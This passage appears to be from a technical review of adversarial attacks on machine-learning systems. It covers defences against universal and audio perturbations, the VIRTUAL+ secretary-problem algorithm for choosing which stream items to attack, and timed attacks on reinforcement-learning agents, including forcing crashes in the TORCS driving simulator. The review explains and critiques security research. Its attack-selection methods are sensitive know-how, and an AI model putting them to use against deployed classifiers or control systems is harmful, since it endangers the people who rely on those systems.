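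Training a network on universal perturbations makes it only a little more robust to them. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more epochs with these perturbations added to half of the images. A newly computed perturbation then fooled the network on 76.2% of test images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure, the rate rose to 80.0%.

Adversarial training was more useful against voice camouflage. It reduced the word error rate under attack from 80.2% to 52.5%, but raised it on clean speech from 11.3% to 18.7%. Chiquier and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether they retrained their network against the stronger recogniser, so an adaptive attacker might cause an error rate above 52.5%. Adding a language model to correct unlikely words raised the error rate under attack to 87.6%, because the language model split nonsense into extra English words.

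Wang and colleagues tried to remove VSMask's noise with a denoiser and four ways of compressing or transforming the recording, but none brought the cloned voice closer to the real one. They accept that someone with full knowledge of VSMask might reconstruct the original speech, and list several methods that could work, including diffusion models.

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* proposes checking whether the action recognised in a video fits its surroundings. If the system labels a clip of a football match as someone applying make-up, a second classifier that has found a ball in the picture could raise an alarm. The researchers did not test this, and they expect comparisons between single frames to work poorly for gestures, because one frame may not show which way the hand is moving.

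Joe and colleagues consider standard defences such as adversarial training unsuitable for online tasks and leave the design of better ones to future work. Adversarial training did reduce the damage in the speech experiments, which suggests that their view of it is too pessimistic, but the recogniser still got more than half the words wrong.

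## Choosing which items in a stream to attack

When a stream consists of complete items, such as photographs sent one after another to a classifier, an attacker can compute any of the three attacks on each item as it arrives. But if they can alter only k of the n items, they have to decide whether to alter each one before seeing how later items compare.

*Online Adversarial Attacks* gives two main reasons for such a limit. The first is that some defences keep a record of past inputs, so each altered item raises the risk of detection. The second is that attacking every item may take too much computing. Only the first reason applies to the paper's own method, in which the attacker computes a perturbation for every item and then decides whether to send the altered item.

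### The secretary problem

This kind of choice is called the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates in random order and must accept or reject each one immediately. Here the attacker is the employer, the items are the candidates, and an item's value is the target model's loss on it after the perturbation.

Suppose an attacker may attack one of three items, with values of 1, 2 and 10, but doesn't know the values in advance. A simple rule is to let the first item pass and then attack the next one with a higher value than the first.

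| Order of arrival | Value taken |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 | 2 |
| 1, 10, 2 | 10 |
| 2, 1, 10 | 10 |
| 2, 10, 1 | 10 |
| 10, 1, 2 | none |
| 10, 2, 1 | none |

The average is 32/6, or about 5.3, while a clairvoyant attacker always gets 10, so the rule achieves 53% of the best possible value on these items. Its competitive ratio is the share it guarantees for any set of values. With three items this is 0.5, because the best item may be worth far more than the others and the rule selects it in half of the orders. Choosing at random guarantees only a third.

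An attacker who can attack only one item in a long stream does best by letting the first 1/e (about 37%) of the items pass, then attacking the next item that is better than all of them. The competitive ratio of this rule is also 1/e.

### VIRTUAL+

The algorithm in *Online Adversarial Attacks*, called VIRTUAL+, extends this rule to k attacks:

1. Let the first t items pass, and keep a list of the k highest values among them.
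2. Compare each later item with the lowest value on the list. If the item is at least as good, attack it and put its value on the list in place of the lowest.
3. Stop after k attacks.

(The printed condition would allow one attack too many, but the proof uses the correct limit.)

Take ten items with values 0.3, 0.9, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1, with k = 2 and t = 4. After four items, the list is 0.9 and 0.6. The attacker skips the fifth item because 0.4 is lower than both. The sixth, at 0.7, is higher than 0.6, so the attacker takes it and the list becomes 0.9 and 0.7. The seventh, at 0.8, is higher than 0.7, so the attacker takes it too and has no attack left for the 1.0. The attacker's total is 1.5, compared with 1.9 for an attacker who could see the whole stream in advance.

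An older algorithm, VIRTUAL, would have attacked only the sixth item. It attacks an item only if the value that drops off the list comes from the watching phase. This rule keeps the attacker within k attacks but often leaves some unused. VIRTUAL+ enforces the limit by counting attacks instead.

The guarantee for k = 2 takes only a few steps to derive. In the worst case, two items are equally valuable and the rest are worthless, so the competitive ratio is the chance of attacking a given one of the two. The attacker takes it if it arrives after the watching phase and they still have an attack left. Let α be the share of the stream that the attacker watches, and x the share that has passed when the item arrives. In a long stream:

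- The attacker has made no attack yet if the two best items so far both came in the watching phase, which has probability (α/x)².
- They have made exactly one with probability 2(α/x)² · ln(x/α).

Adding these and integrating over x from α to 1 gives

α · [3(1 − α) + 2α · ln α]

This peaks at 0.427 when α = 0.382. The same approach gives ratios of at least 0.457 for k = 3 and 0.4769 for k = 4, with a watching phase of about 39%. These were the best guarantees for any algorithm with a single watching phase. For k from 5 to 100, an algorithm called SINGLE-REF guarantees higher ratios. It compares every later item with one fixed item from the watching phase.

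### If the order isn't random

The guarantees assume that the items come in random order. In real streams they often don't, since neighbouring video frames look alike and easy targets may come in clusters. The attacker also has to know n to set the length of the watching phase, though they can fix n by deciding when to start and stop.

Earlier data can replace some of the watching. Kaplan, Naori and Raz (2019), in *Competitive Analysis with a Sample and the Secretary Problem*, consider someone who picks one of n items after seeing h others, where chance decides which items fall into which group. If h is less than n, they can take the first item that beats everything in the sample. Even in the worst possible order, this guarantees a share of

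h / (n + h − 1)

and no rule can guarantee more. For a stream of 1,000 items, 100 earlier items give a guarantee of 0.09, 500 give 0.33 and 999 give 0.5. Further data barely raise it.

When items arrive in random order, a sample as large as the stream gives a guarantee of 0.63, and the attacker no longer needs the watching phase once h reaches about 57% of n. Kaplan and colleagues prove that a rule that guarantees 0.5 in the worst order can guarantee no more than 0.5 in random order, so no single rule gives both guarantees in full. Their results require the earlier items to be a fair sample, and yesterday's footage from the same camera may not be one if the weather has changed.

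### Estimating an item's value

An attacker without access to the target model can estimate an item's value by attacking a substitute model and using the substitute's loss.

*Online Adversarial Attacks* gives a bound for this case. If each of the k truly best items has a probability of at least γ of being among the k with the highest estimates, the competitive ratio is at least γ times what it would be with exact values. On MNIST, with k = 1,000 and 10,000 images, the two groups had 230 to 324 items in common, depending on the attack, compared with 100 expected by chance. An overlap that small would reduce a guarantee of 0.45 to between 0.10 and 0.15.

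In practice, the attacker can do much better than that, because the chosen items need to fool the target but don't have to be the best ones. With the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, VIRTUAL+ picked only 29% of the 1,000 best items and collected 55.5% of the highest possible total loss. Yet 85.2% of its choices fooled the target, compared with 86.5% for a perfect selection.

### Results on three image datasets

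For each run, the researchers shuffled the test images into a stream and drew a substitute and a target at random from a collection of trained networks. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet collections had five architectures with five networks each. The attacker never queried the target, but attacked every image on the substitute with either one fast gradient sign step or 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). VIRTUAL+ then selected k of the results to submit. The researchers averaged 1,000 runs on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only five on ImageNet.

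The table gives the share of 1,000 submitted images that fooled the target. The last column is for an attacker who selects images by the target's true loss.

| Data | Attack | Random choice | VIRTUAL+ | True loss known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One sign step | 45.7% | 82.9% | 83.6% |
| MNIST | PGD | 67.9% | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | One sign step | 59.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 68.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
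| ImageNet | One sign step | 65.0% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 73.8% | 76.4% | 76.8% |

VIRTUAL+ came within about a percentage point of the perfect selection in every row. The gain over random choice is less certain. In the second row, random choice beats an attacker who knows the true losses, which shouldn't happen if both faced the same models. The random baseline for the sign step on MNIST also drops from 64.1% at k = 10 to 45.7% at k = 1,000, although the expected success rate of a random choice doesn't depend on k. The researchers probably averaged the baseline over too few pairs of models.

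### Why the weaker attack did better

With VIRTUAL+, the single sign step beat PGD on all three datasets, whether k was 10, 100 or 1,000. This is surprising because PGD is much better at raising the loss of the model it attacks.

The researchers' explanation is that PGD makes the substitute's loss a poor predictor of success on the target. Many PGD examples have a very high loss on the substitute but fail on the target, so an attacker who selects by loss picks too many of these failures. After a single sign step, a high loss predicts success more reliably.

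That can't be the whole reason, because PGD also did worse than the sign step when the attacker knew the target's true loss, with success rates on ImageNet of 76.8% and 96.2%, respectively. PGD perturbations may fit the substitute too closely to transfer to some of the other networks. A further test on MNIST supports this explanation. When the substitute and the target had the same architecture, the sign step's advantage almost disappeared, with success rates at k = 100 of 98.6% for the sign step and 97.6% for PGD.

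### When robust models were easier to attack

The researchers repeated the experiment on adversarially trained networks from a public challenge by Madry and co-authors. These are the results for k = 100:

| Data and attack | Random choice, ordinary | Random choice, robust | VIRTUAL+, ordinary | VIRTUAL+, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sign step | 47.8% | 2.1% | 82.5% | 42.2% |
| MNIST, PGD | 67.2% | 1.9% | 49.3% | 32.8% |
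| CIFAR-10, sign step | 59.2% | 32.6% | 86.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 70.4% | 38.9% | 80.1% | 97.1% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training roughly halved the success of random choice but raised the success of VIRTUAL+. The MNIST networks became harder to fool, as expected, although the paper describes the CIFAR-10 result as general. Only about 2% of all MNIST images, or roughly 200, fooled the robust target. An attacker who had to submit 1,000 could therefore succeed with at most a fifth of them, and VIRTUAL+ succeeded with 12.7%.

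The researchers attribute the CIFAR-10 result to how well the loss separates successful attacks from failed ones. Suppose three of ten attacks on a robust model succeed, and those three have by far the highest losses. A random pick succeeds 30% of the time, but an attacker who picks the three with the highest losses always succeeds. Now suppose six of ten attacks on an ordinary model succeed, but some of the failures also have high losses. A random pick succeeds 60% of the time, and the top three may include a failure.

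However, some of the apparent weakness of robust models in this comparison may come from a better-matched substitute. On the robust CIFAR-10 networks, the success rate of the perfect selection was the same in every run, which suggests that the researchers used a single pair of models. The results for ordinary networks average over many pairs, including some where attacks transfer badly. In the MNIST test with matching architectures, VIRTUAL+ succeeded 97 to 99% of the time on ordinary networks.

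### Timing attacks on agents that play and drive

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a network that plays a video game, to choose actions that earn the most reward over time. The agent receives a complete observation at each step, so an attacker can perturb the observation like any other image. The first such attacks, in 2017, applied the fast gradient sign method at every step.

When an attacker perturbs every frame, many of the perturbations achieve nothing. In Pong, for example, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves while the ball is far away. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposes attacking only when the agent strongly prefers one action. The attacker subtracts the probability of the agent's least preferred action from that of its most preferred one, and attacks if the difference reaches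 a threshold β. At β = 0.5, the attacker would act when the probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 (a difference of 0.88), but not when they are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 (a difference of 0.03).

The attack then uses the Carlini-Wagner method under L∞, with the least preferred action as the target. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the agents' scores as much as attacking every step. The threshold β does not cap the number of attacks, so the attacker has to find a suitable value by trial.

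An agent's strong preference for one action does not always mean that a mistake would be dangerous. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the timed attack in the driving simulator TORCS tended to strike on straight stretches of road, which are less dangerous than corners. The agent strongly prefers one action there but can recover from a wrong one.

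The critical point attack estimates the damage directly, using a network to predict how the game will continue with and without a forced mistake. The attacker acts if the two predicted outcomes differ by more than a set threshold. In TORCS, the attacker tried 200 steering angles at each step and predicted the car's distance from the middle of the track three steps later. With a well-chosen threshold, altering one observation was usually enough to cause a crash or loss of control.

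This attack needs someone to define damage for each task. In the alternative, the antagonist attack, a second network learns when to strike and which action to force, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Sun and colleagues report how many steps each method had to attack for a similar effect:

| Task | Timed attack of Lin and colleagues | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
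| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 of 400 | 1 | – |

On four simulated robots, the antagonist needed between one and five steps to reduce the reward sharply. Sun and colleagues compare their methods with the earlier paper's figure of 25% of steps. But in their own tests, the timed attack needed only 9.0% of the steps in Pong and 4.5% in Breakout, which was still more than their methods needed.

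The guarantees from the secretary problem don't apply to these agents, because each forced action changes the later observations and so the value of attacking them. It is also unclear whether the attacks are fast enough to use on a real robot. Sun and colleagues say that an antagonist can defeat a robot within 20 milliseconds, but they get this figure by multiplying five steps by the simulator's 4 milliseconds per step. It leaves out the time needed to compute the Carlini-Wagner perturbations, during which a real robot, unlike a simulated one, would keep moving.

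### Do these attacks need several passes?

*Online Adversarial Attacks* claims that the attacks of Gong, Lin, Sun and their colleagues need several passes through the stream, and so cannot work in a realistic setting where each item appears only once.

This claim is wrong about Gong and colleagues, who train their network on stored recordings but attack a new recording in a single pass. The appendix that defends the claim cites a different paper by Gong and other co-authors, about attackers who record a whole command and play it back.

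It is also wrong for the timed attack of Lin and colleagues, which uses only the agent's current action probabilities and requires no training. Their paper also contains a second attack, which trains a network to predict future video frames and uses it to lure the agent into a chosen state. The appendix seems to treat the two attacks as one.

The objection applies more strongly to Sun and colleagues. They trained their prediction model on about 20 million frames and each antagonist for the simulated robots on 8 million, attacking the agent repeatedly. Game situations recur, so the attacker may already have encountered the ones in the test. The final attack still goes through each new episode only once.

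The claim therefore conflates learning from earlier data with returning to items that have passed. VIRTUAL+ also depends on earlier data when the attacker lacks access to the target, because someone has to train the substitute model on similar images. But it needs much less preparation for a particular target than Sun's attacks, and unlike the other three, it has a proven guarantee.
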